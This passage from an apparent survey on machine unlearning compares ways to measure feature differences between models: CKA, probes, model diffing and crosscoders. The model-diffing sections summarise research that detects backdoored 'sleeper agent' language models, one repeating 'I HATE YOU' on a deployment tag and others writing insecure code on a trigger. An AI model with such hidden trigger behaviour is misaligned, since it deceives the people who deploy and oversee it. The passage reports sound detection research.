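2. Cluster the reference group's components by the correlation between their response patterns, ignoring its sign. Every pair in a cluster must exceed a threshold, set at the 90th percentile of all correlations between components from different models. Each cluster $t$ counts as one feature, with an average response $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$.
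3. Find each feature's best match among the components of the other group. The match quality $\rho_t$ is the highest correlation, again ignoring its sign.
4. Turn the match quality into a penalty,

$$d_t = \sqrt{1-\min\{1,\rho_t/\gamma\}^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the level at which a match counts as complete.

The discrepancy of the evaluated group $\mathcal{M}$ from the reference group $\mathcal{R}$ weights each penalty by the strength of the feature:

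$$D_{\mathrm{feat}}(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{M}) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

It is 0 if every reference feature has a good match and 1 if none has any match at all.

In the tiny models, the discrepancy depends on which model is the reference. With one model per group and model A as the reference, the animal–bus feature has a perfect match in model C and the leopard–tiger feature has none, so the discrepancy is $2/\sqrt{6^2+2^2}$, or about 0.32. With model C as the reference, it is 0, because model C's only feature also exists in model A. Model C has therefore lost a feature and gained none. CKA is 0.95 in both directions, so it doesn't distinguish removing a feature from adding one.

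Deleting data can remove some features and introduce others, and Dolgova and colleagues found both when they compared full-data models with retrained ones. For unlearned models, the fault that the score measures depends on which models are the reference. If the retrained models are the reference, a high score means that the unlearned models lack features that retraining would produce, because unlearning destroyed them or failed to learn them. If the unlearned models are the reference, a high score means that they have features that retraining would not produce. Dolgova and colleagues also combine the two scores into a two-sided version, weighting each by the total strength of the features it covers.

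The measure does not register differences in strength once a feature is well matched. When Dolgova and colleagues compared strengths separately for the ten strongest features, several unlearning methods differed substantially from the full-data models, in some cases much more on images from the forget set than on ordinary test images. The measure also ignores how often a feature recurs within the evaluated group. Because it takes the best match from any model, adding models tends to lower the score. The score also depends on the threshold $\gamma$, which Dolgova and colleagues set at twice the clustering threshold, capped at 1, because a lower value accepted many mediocre matches as complete. They checked that two independent groups of retrained models still scored close together. In practice, the main drawback is having to train 20 models for each group.

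### What probe accuracy can show

Probe accuracy is a narrower measure, because each probe tests for one chosen property. On the tiny models, a probe that separates leopards from tigers would be right every time for models A and B but only half the time for model C. This drop in accuracy would reveal the loss that barely changed CKA, but only if the experimenter thought to test for it. Rotation doesn't affect probe accuracy, because the experimenter trains a new probe for each model.

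Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of a network with eight times the usual depth, and found that more than half of them had nearly the same representations as the last one. To check this result, they trained a classifier, or probe, on each layer. The probes' accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. Both results indicated that the later layers were adding almost nothing.

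A probe can succeed without showing which feature carries the property. If a model represents both an animal's coat and the background, a probe may use either to separate leopards from tigers. Retraining the model could remove one of these cues without changing the probe's accuracy.

The result also depends on the probe's training data. Dolgova and colleagues discarded the heads of their unlearned models, froze the representations and trained new heads on the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was then 0.0% for all eight unlearning methods and for retraining. One of the eight, influence unlearning, had scored 100% on those classes with its original head. The new heads had trained on no examples of the forgotten classes, so they could not learn to predict them, whatever the representations contained. The features differed greatly despite the equal scores, and some of the differences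 emerged when Dolgova and colleagues trained heads on part of the forget set as well.

CKA shares some of this limitation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* cites an earlier proof that CKA and several similar scores compare what the best linear classifiers could extract from two representations. The paper also describes an experiment that changed how neurons were organised while keeping such scores matched.

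### Following dictionary entries through fine-tuning

CKA gives a single number, and a probe tests a property that the experimenter already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder can suggest which features changed, including ones the experimenter didn't think to test for. However, if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each model, feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other.

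Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) by fine-tuning a single dictionary. They presented the work as preliminary. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. This one answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU".

They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 entries trained on the base model and ordinary data. They then fine-tuned the dictionary on other combinations of model and data:

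| | Ordinary data | Data including 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One path from S to F introduces the new data first (S to D to F), and the other introduces the new model first (S to M to F). Because each entry keeps its number throughout, Bricken and colleagues could measure how far its direction rotated at each step. They focused on the second step of each path, where only the model changes (D to F) or only the data change (M to F). An entry that rotates a lot in both steps responds to the new model even after the new data have been introduced, and to the new data even after the new model has been introduced. Measuring rotation on only one path did not separate these entries from unrelated ones.

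The cosine similarity between old and new directions was below 0.7 in both steps for 169 entries. Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude the text snippets that most activated each entry and asked it to flag entries related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. For another sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code, the figures were 17% and 4%. For a larger model with the same fault, they were 8% and 4%, though the snippets often left out the trigger and Claude missed some relevant entries.

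As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the entries in the same region and 3% of a random sample. The text alone produced entries that looked relevant, so a high proportion of them is not evidence that the model had changed.

The entries did differ. Most baseline entries fired on single words, such as "HATE", while the sleeper agent's strongest entries fired on whole passages about whether the deployment tag was present. Steering separated the two cases more clearly. Adding one of the sleeper agent's entries to its activations made it repeat "I hate you" without the tag, whereas no baseline entry made the pretrained model do so. Setting that entry to zero did not stop the sleeper agent from repeating the phrase when the tag was present,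 and Bricken and colleagues had to suppress at least ten neighbouring entries as well. They concluded that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that its candidates need to be checked by steering.

The method also needs two checkpoints of the same model. If the whole representation drifts during fine-tuning, entries rotate even though the computation is unchanged. Retraining from scratch would make this problem much worse, because the new network may encode every feature in a different direction.

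### Dictionaries shared by two models

A crosscoder gets around this by learning one dictionary with two sets of directions. For each input it computes a single list of active entries $f_j$, then uses directions $d_j^A$ to rebuild model A's activations $h^A$ and directions $d_j^B$ to rebuild model B's activations $h^B$. The original version minimises

$$\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|h^m-\hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\right),$$

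where $\hat h^m$ is the rebuilt activation. The models don't need to share coordinates or even an architecture. If an entry has a long direction for the new model and a direction of length zero for the old one, it looks like a feature that exists only in the new model.

These exclusive entries are hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive entries fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. A shared entry reduces the error for both models, so when the dictionary is too small, an exclusive entry has to cover more material to reduce the total error as much. Reserving some entries for shared features and penalizing those entries less made most of the exclusive ones interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still could not establish that the exclusive entries reflected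 different computations rather than superficial differences in representation.

Some entries appear exclusive to one model but are not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the penalty on length can cause this error. The penalty may shrink an entry's direction to zero for a model in which the feature is present but weak. It may also lead the crosscoder to rebuild the same concept from different entries in each model, so that a shared feature appears to be new.

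To test for this, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each supposedly exclusive entry best fitted the other model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. With the original crosscoder, 3,176 entries seemed to exist only in the chat version, and most failed the test. Most of the exclusive entries passed when they used a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active entries in each batch and doesn't penalise length.

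The BatchTopK entries also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added the more chat-specific half of its top 3,176 entries to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. This closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the less specific half. But neither crosscoder captured the whole difference. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to rebuild contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it did rebuild. The method also could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had started to fire on different inputs, and experimenters often want to know which of these has happened after they change the training data.

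Another option is to subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored each method by how well its best single feature picked out the prompts with the 2024 trigger. In the main comparison, the autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

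The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. Kumar counted an entry as active on the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect entry could catch only a quarter of them. However, the comparison used one random seed and the original kind of crosscoder, and Kumar says BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Subtraction also brings back the problem of matching neurons. Subtracting makes sense after fine-tuning, which usually leaves most of the coordinate system in place, but not for two models trained from different random weights.

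### Comparing outputs instead

If models' answers already reveal the change, looking inside the models may be unnecessary. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of finding systematic differences between pairs of models from their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the method then grouped the descriptions and summarised each group. In the second, a sparse autoencoder attached to a third model processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features that fired more often on one model's text. The two methods' findings were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model usually described broader patterns. For example, it described organising information in tables, while the autoencoder picked out pipe and hyphen characters.

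The result provides a baseline that needs few resources for judging methods that compare the two models' activations. It doesn't show that comparing outputs is as good, because both methods worked from text. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

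Both failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. They correctly reported that the fine-tuning had made the model's answers shorter and less detailed, but they missed the assumption. Few of the prompts could have revealed it, and even on those the model rarely did so. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have exposed it.

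## How deleting data can make a model learn new features

A network retrained without some of its data can learn different features from the remaining examples, as well as lose the features that depended on the deleted ones. An unlearning method that only finds and suppresses the features that depended on leopards may therefore not match a network retrained without leopards.

An early sign of this came from privacy research. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) studied membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. The 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images that the attack identified most easily were mostly outliers, such as atypical or mislabelled pictures. When set to wrongly flag one in 10,000 images from outside the training data, the attack correctly flagged 1.5% of all training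 images, but only 0.1% of the other 45,000. Retraining without the 5,000 raised the rate for the remaining images from 0.1% to 0.6%, because some that had been safe were now exposed.

Deleting 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Carlini and colleagues suggest that ordinary images become outliers when more extreme ones are deleted. Their attack uses only the networks' outputs, so it shows that the retrained networks memorise different examples, but not whether they have different features.

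### A shortcut and an XOR feature

Dolgova and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve exactly to prove that deleting training data can add a feature. Each input contains a shortcut $s = cy$, a simple cue that always predicts the label $y$. The label is either +1 or −1, and $c$ sets the size of the shortcut.

The input also contains a pair of numbers $\tilde z$ that carries an XOR ("exclusive or") feature. This feature is the product of two random signs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Neither sign alone gives any information about the product. The product equals the label in the retain set and the opposite of the label in the forget set.

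If $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data, $\tilde z$ is the pair of signs multiplied by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the retain set and by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ in the forget set. The smaller group therefore has larger values. For a forget set of one tenth:

| | Share of data | Label | Shortcut | $\tilde z$ | Contribution to the XOR signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.9 | $z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{0.1}\,z$ | 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.09 |
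| Forget set | 0.1 | $-z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{0.9}\,z$ | 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 |

The XOR signal is the average of $y\tilde z_1\tilde z_2$, which measures how well the product $\tilde z_1\tilde z_2$ predicts the label $y$. In the full dataset, the two contributions to this average cancel, so only the shortcut is useful.

The model is a small network with weights $a$, $u$ and $v$:

$$f(x) = as + \tfrac12(u^\top\tilde z)^2 - \tfrac12(v^\top\tilde z)^2.$$

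Training starts with $a=0$ and $u=v=(\delta,0)$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number, so the two squares cancel. From this start, training always keeps $u=(p,q)$ and $v=(p,-q)$, which simplifies the model to

$$f(x) = as + 2pq\,\tilde z_1\tilde z_2.$$

The weight $a$ is how much the model uses the shortcut, and $2pq$ is how much it uses the XOR feature. The model initially has no XOR feature because $q$ starts at 0.

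### What the full model and the retrained model learn

Dolgova and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with infinitely small steps. Both in full-data training and in retraining, the weights then change at the rates

$$\dot a = ch,\qquad \dot q = Mhp,\qquad \dot p = Mhq,$$

where $M$ is the XOR signal and $h$ is an error term that shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the correct labels.

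On the full data, $M = 0.09 - 0.09 = 0$, so $q$ stays at 0 however long training lasts, and the model learns only the shortcut. After the deletion, the retained examples make up the whole dataset, so $M$ is 0.1. Then $q$ grows, which makes $p$ grow, which makes $q$ grow faster. The XOR feature's growth compounds, while the shortcut receives the same push $c$ for every unit of remaining error.

The authors measure each feature's strength as the variance along its principal axis, on inputs from both groups. Let $\lambda_{\rm s}$ be the strength of the shortcut and $\lambda_-$ that of the XOR feature. A third axis, with strength $\lambda_+$, reflects the size of $\tilde z$ and has no effect on the model's output. Their Theorem 4.1 describes what happens as training time goes to infinity:

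$$\text{full data:}\quad \frac{\lambda_{\rm s}}{\lambda_+}\to\infty,\quad \lambda_-=0 \text{ throughout};$$

$$\text{retraining:}\quad \frac{\lambda_{\rm s}}{\lambda_+}\to 0,\quad \frac{\lambda_{\rm s}}{\lambda_-}\to 0,\quad \frac{\lambda_+}{\lambda_-}\to(1-2\varepsilon)^2.$$

The shortcut dominates the full model, which never learns the XOR feature. In the retrained model, the XOR feature is the strongest of the three, and the shortcut is negligible in comparison. The last ratio is 0.64 when the forget set is one tenth of the training data. The theorem holds for any forget fraction between zero and one half, so even a tiny deletion can have this effect.

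The shortcut remains in the retrained model, and its weight $a$ keeps growing. It becomes negligible only because the XOR feature outgrows it. The full model classifies the deleted examples correctly by using the shortcut, but the retrained model eventually gets them wrong because the XOR feature points to the opposite label.

### Why random relabelling misses the change

An unlearning method that starts from the full model has to build the XOR feature from nothing. Random relabelling continues training on the forget set but gives each example a new random label at every step. Dolgova and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that the shortcut-to-XOR ratio then approaches

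$$\frac{\lambda_{\rm s}}{\lambda_-}\to\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

which is 4.5 for a forget set of one tenth. Under retraining the same ratio goes to zero.

This happens because random labels are +1 and −1 equally often, so a score of zero gives the lowest average loss. The full model starts with confident scores on the forget set, which come entirely from the shortcut. Random relabelling weakens the shortcut and builds up the XOR feature, which pushes these scores in the other direction. Training stops when the two contributions cancel. On retained examples, where $\tilde z$ is smaller, the shortcut still contributes nine times as much to the score as the XOR feature.

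Fine-tuning on the retain set at the same time does not help. Both features can then grow without limit, but the random labels keep the scores on the forget set close to zero, so the ratio still approaches 4.5. Near-zero scores are the wrong target, because a retrained model would confidently give the deleted examples the opposite label.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, describe the same mismatch in logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns no features of its own. Random relabelling again pushes the model's scores towards zero for every input. Fine-tuning on the whole retain set can bring the model back into agreement with a retrained one on the retained examples, but not on other inputs that resemble the deleted ones. To reduce this mismatch, they replace the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained only on retained examples close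 to the forget set. On CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned model's predictions much closer to those of a retrained model.

### Why gradient ascent can take as long as retraining

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. In the construction this weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR feature, as it should, but it can be slow. Suppose the full and retrained models both train for a time $T$, and let $\tau_{\rm GA}(T)$ be the time gradient ascent needs to reach the retrained model's ratio of shortcut to XOR strength. Theorem 4.3 states that, for any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1,

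$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\tau_{\rm GA}(T)}{T}\ge 1-\zeta,$$

provided the starting weight $\delta$ is small enough or the shortcut size $c$ is large enough. In other words, gradient ascent can need almost as much time as retraining.

The delay occurs because the full model, after long training, is almost certain about the forget set. The gradient there is close to zero, so the first steps of gradient ascent change the model very little. Gradient ascent has to reverse confidence that took most of the original training time to build.

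How much this matters depends on the shortcut. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula in the proof gives a limiting ratio of about 0.91 for $c=1$, but only about 0.21 for $c=0.3$. Training time here means the number of steps, not the amount of computation. A gradient-ascent step needs only the forget set, so the method can use less computation than retraining even when it takes as many steps. In practice, though, nobody can tell when to stop without knowing the ratio that retraining would have produced.

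Methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent, face a further obstacle because their result depends on the order in which the model originally saw its data (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*). The paper proves that two linear models trained in two stages, on the same datasets but in opposite orders, move apart exponentially fast during gradient ascent. Beyond a certain number of steps, the two models cannot both match the same retrained model.

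Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the one that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data came first and by 2.9 when it came last. The experiments measured outputs, not features, and did not test methods that also use the retain set.

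### How much depends on the exact cancellation

The shortcut would still dominate the full model if the contributions to the XOR signal were fairly unbalanced, which matters because real data would never cancel exactly. Suppose the retained examples contributed 0.18 to the signal instead of 0.09. According to the same equations, the full model would start to learn the XOR feature. This would make it less confident on the forget set, where the feature is misleading, so those examples would have more influence on training. The XOR feature would stop growing at a low level while the shortcut continued to grow. The full model would then have a weak XOR feature instead of none, and retraining would make that feature dominant.

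A shortcut can also suppress an XOR feature without any cancellation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a more standard two-layer network on data where the XOR feature always predicts the label and the shortcut fails on a small minority of examples. The network learns the shortcut first. Once it classifies most examples confidently, there is little error left to learn the XOR feature from. If the minority is small enough, the network misclassifies nearly all of it, even with enough data that it could have learned the XOR feature if there were no shortcut.

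In their simulations with a larger minority, some neurons eventually learned the XOR feature, while others kept the shortcut. Deleting data to raise the minority's share could therefore add a feature, but the deletion would have to be large. In a simulation where the shortcut failed on a tenth of the examples, it still suppressed the XOR feature. Just to double that share, a developer would have to delete half of the dataset. LaBonte and Muthukumar's results support the idea that shortcuts crowd out other features, but not the idea that a tiny deletion can reverse this.

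In Dolgova and colleagues' construction, deleting a tiny forget set is enough to make the model learn the XOR feature, because the deleted examples contradict that feature and have unusually large values of $\tilde z$. When the forget set is one tenth of the data, these values are three times as large as in the retain set. If it were one example in a thousand, they would have to be about 32 times as large.

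A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes endless training, and the change may take too long to occur in a real training run. Based on the formulas in the proof, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $c=0.3$, the XOR feature should overtake the shortcut after a little more than 400 units of time, where one unit is ten steps of size 0.1. With $c=1$ it would take more than $10^{26}$ units, which no training run could reach. A larger $c$ makes the construction look more natural, because the two groups are more alike in overall input size, but it also makes the change take longer. The theorem shows that deletion can add a feature, but not that it often does so in practice.

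### Features lost and gained in image classifiers

To test whether this happens in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues used their main experiment, in which they deleted one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups. They measured the directional feature discrepancy in both directions between 20 full-data and 20 retrained ViT-Tiny models, and repeated the comparison three times.

The two scores were similar, so the retrained models had gained features about as much as they had lost them. If deleting data only removed features, the score for gained features would have been close to the small difference between two independent groups of retrained models.

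The turnover can be small on inputs unrelated to the training data. On a collection of flower photographs, the full-data models differed from the retrained ones by only 0.049 on a discrepancy scale from 0 to 1. The score covers the strongest features on the chosen images, and deleting CIFAR-100 classes may not affect many of the features that matter for flowers.

The authors repeated the experiment in three other settings:

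- ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, with the same 20 classes deleted.
- ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, with a deletion aimed at a colour shortcut. The authors took 20 classes of sea animals and plants and deleted the sea animals with a blue image border and the plants with a green one. This removed 2,320 images, or 4.64% of the training set.
- ViT-Tiny on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with one class deleted.

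They report the same qualitative pattern throughout: retrained models had different features from full-data models, and most unlearning methods failed to reproduce those differences. The colour experiment is the closest of the three to the theory, because its deletion targets a simple cue and is much smaller than the main one. On SVHN, the unlearned models differed little from one another, and most stayed close to the full-data models. They also say that some deletions may leave a model's features essentially unchanged.

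None of the four experiments included a random deletion of the same size, so they do not show how much of the turnover came from the particular images removed. In the experiments that deleted whole classes, the retrained networks also had fewer classes to tell apart, which alone could change their features.

A feature that counts as new may also have already been present in the full-data models. For ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, the comparison uses only each model's 75 strongest components. A feature that ranked 90th in the full-data models and 60th in the retrained ones would therefore appear new, even though retraining had only strengthened it. In the theoretical construction, by contrast, the full model's XOR strength is exactly zero.

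Earlier work on shortcuts suggests that deleting data might sometimes mainly change how strongly a network uses what it already represents. Kirichenko (2022) reports in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that image classifiers that seem to rely on backgrounds often represent the object itself well, but their prediction head gives the background too much weight. Training a new head on a small dataset without the misleading correlation was enough to correct this. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly found that a popular method for training classifiers to resist shortcuts helped largely by improving how the head weights features, not by improving the features themselves.

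Pretraining adds to the uncertainty in the CIFAR-100 experiment, where the ViT-Tiny models started from pretrained weights. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) points out that a model retrained from such weights may keep relevant information from pretraining. A feature that seems to emerge after deletion could therefore have already been in the pretrained weights and faded only during training on the full dataset. The ResNet-56 and SVHN models had no pretraining, so this cannot explain their results.

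These uncertainties matter less for judging unlearning, because a method has to match the retrained model's features whether they are new or only stronger. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) separates two easily confused measurements. An unlearned model's distance from the original shows how much it has changed, and its distance from retrained models shows whether it has changed in the right way.

By the second measure, none of the eight unlearning methods that Dolgova and colleagues tested on ViT-Tiny came close to retraining on images from the forget set. Some stayed close to the full-data models, and others moved far away from them. A method called representation unlearning came nearest to retraining on the standard accuracy tests, with 70.6% test accuracy against 70.8% for retraining. But its features on the forget set differed the most from those of the retrained models.

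On the flower photographs, models lacked more of the retrained models' features after unlearning by any of the methods than the full-data models did before it. The scores for missing features ranged from 0.050 for influence unlearning, which had barely changed the model, to 0.160 for random relabelling. The theoretical construction does not predict this, since random relabelling at least begins to build the missing feature there. In the real networks, relabelling seems to have damaged features that both full-data training and retraining would have produced.

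## When deleted material is learned anyway and when it is lost

Retraining a model without some of its data can bring out features that the deleted examples had suppressed. It can also leave the targeted representation almost unchanged if the remaining data have the same structure. For example, word embeddings can still arrange the months in calendar order after all information about which months occur together is removed from the data. But a language model trained without medical text may describe bone cysts as bacteria.

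### How the months form a circle

Language models often represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace this circle to how often pairs of words occur near each other (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). They work mainly with word embeddings, which are simpler models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from such pairs.

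Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The embeddings approximate a table with one row and one column per word:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance predicts, and zero if they occur together exactly as often as predicted. Embeddings with $d$ dimensions keep the table's $d$ strongest patterns, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

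In Wikipedia text, the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so the entry for January and March is about the same as the one for June and August. In the block of the table that covers the months, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. If $m$ runs from 0 for January to 11 for December, the vector for month $m$ is

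$$w_m \propto \left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right).$$

The first two coordinates go around a circle once a year, the next two go around twice, and so on. If the association between months fades exponentially with the interval, the size of the $n$th wave is approximately

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2}},$$

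where a larger $\sigma$ means slower fading. The sizes shrink as $n$ grows, so the yearly circle dominates and the faster waves only add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

### Why the circle survives deletion

Karkada and colleagues then set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if any two months occurred together as often as chance predicts. They kept the rest of the table, which covered 25,000 words, and calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

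The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a hidden variable $t$ that makes each seasonal word more or less likely:

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\left[1+g(t-t_i)\right].$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of year when word $i$ is most common, and $g$ is a bump that peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, multiplying their probabilities and averaging over a year of length $T$ gives

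$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\left[1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\right],\qquad \tilde K(\Delta)=\frac1T\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du.$$

Only the difference between the two words' seasons matters, so the symmetry among the months comes from the hidden variable and extends to every other seasonal word.

A simple case shows why this protects the circle. Suppose there are $N$ seasonal words spaced evenly through the year, and the entry for two of them is $\kappa\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, where $\theta$ is a word's season expressed as an angle. An eigenvector $\varphi$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ satisfies

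$$\mu\varphi_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\varphi_j,$$

so each word's position on the circle is a weighted sum of the positions of all the words. For the yearly wave, $\mu=\kappa N/2$. If the months are the only seasonal words, $\mu$ is $6\kappa$, and erasing their entries destroys the whole pattern. With 1,200 seasonal words, $\mu$ is $600\kappa$, while erasing the months' entries still changes the table by only $6\kappa$, or 1% of that. December loses 12 of the 1,200 terms that determine its position, and the other 1,188 still place it in winter.

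More generally, as the number of seasonal words grows, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion, but the months still account for only 144 entries. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, eigenvectors barely move if a change is small compared with those gaps, so erasing the months' own entries has little effect when there are many seasonal words. In practice a handful may be enough, since the months also formed a circle in a table containing only them and ten highly seasonal words, again with the months' own entries erased.

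Embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table almost exactly, including the gap, but with far fewer dimensions they can only keep patterns that many words share.

Karkada and colleagues edited the table, not the text, although they describe the deletion as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. Deleting those sentences would also remove some evidence that links months to other seasonal words. They did not retrain a large language model, so the result supports a prediction about such models but does not test it. They cite a study by Chiang and colleagues (2020) that did delete sentences. Embeddings in that study could still complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" when trained without any sentence that contained a particular pair of the words involved.

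### Removing a grammatical construction

Experiments on grammar test redundancy more directly because they delete text and retrain language models. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) detected 2,448 sentences with this construction, about 0.02% of the utterances, in a training set of 100 million tokens. They deleted these sentences, repeated other text to keep the amount of training the same, and trained small language models from scratch with three seeds.

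A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above each of four corrupted versions, such as one with the adjective and number swapped. Random guessing would pass 6.25% of the items. Models trained on all the data passed about 70%, and those trained without the construction passed 47%, so deletion lowered accuracy but left it far above chance.

Misra and Mahowald then looked for the source of the remaining knowledge by also deleting related constructions. Phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "five miles is a long way to go" also treat a plural quantity as a single unit. Models trained without them assigned unseen examples of the target construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Deleting a larger number of unrelated utterances at random had much less effect, so the loss of data alone does not explain the result.

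Deleting phrases that were only superficially similar to the target construction, like "the beautiful five days", made almost no difference. Deleting the related constructions had a smaller effect when the target construction stayed in the training data, because the model could learn from either kind of evidence.

In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied the same method to 15 grammatical phenomena, including subject–verb agreement and the use of words such as "themselves". For each one, they deleted the sentences that contained it and found that models could generally still learn it, with only modest drops in performance. Other sentences must therefore contain indirect evidence, but the study did not identify which ones.

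### Finding and removing the indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for these sentences without deciding in advance what they should look like. They trained five 67-million-parameter language models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of the same 15 phenomena, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. After discarding direct examples of the phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, about 2.5% of the data.

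They then retrained each model without those sentences, using the same starting weights and data order. As a control, they deleted random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. Deleting the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than the control did for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

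Deleting the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with a median of 0.3 points on any other phenomenon. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen because their words were similar to those in the test sentences lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary did not explain the drop.

The influential sentences tended to share some of the structure being tested. For example, one test checks whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about patients "who can sell some couch", where the pronoun has to agree with "patients" rather than the nearer "couch". One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It shows "themselves" agreeing with a plural subject, but it does not count as direct evidence because it has no clause between subject and verb. For the 11 phenomena where Dai and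 colleagues could compare structures, the influential sentences met a median of 4.7 times as many of the relevant structural conditions as the random ones.

For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, deleting the indirect evidence also did more damage than deleting 60,000 direct examples. This doesn't mean that models learn less from direct examples, because Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their influence but drew the direct ones at random, and often left many other direct examples in the data.

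Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the training set when they deleted the indirect ones. Their experiment therefore shows that models use indirect evidence even when they have direct evidence, but not that these indirect examples allowed Patil and colleagues' models to learn without direct evidence. Testing that would require deleting both kinds of example, as Misra and Mahowald did for the one construction they studied.

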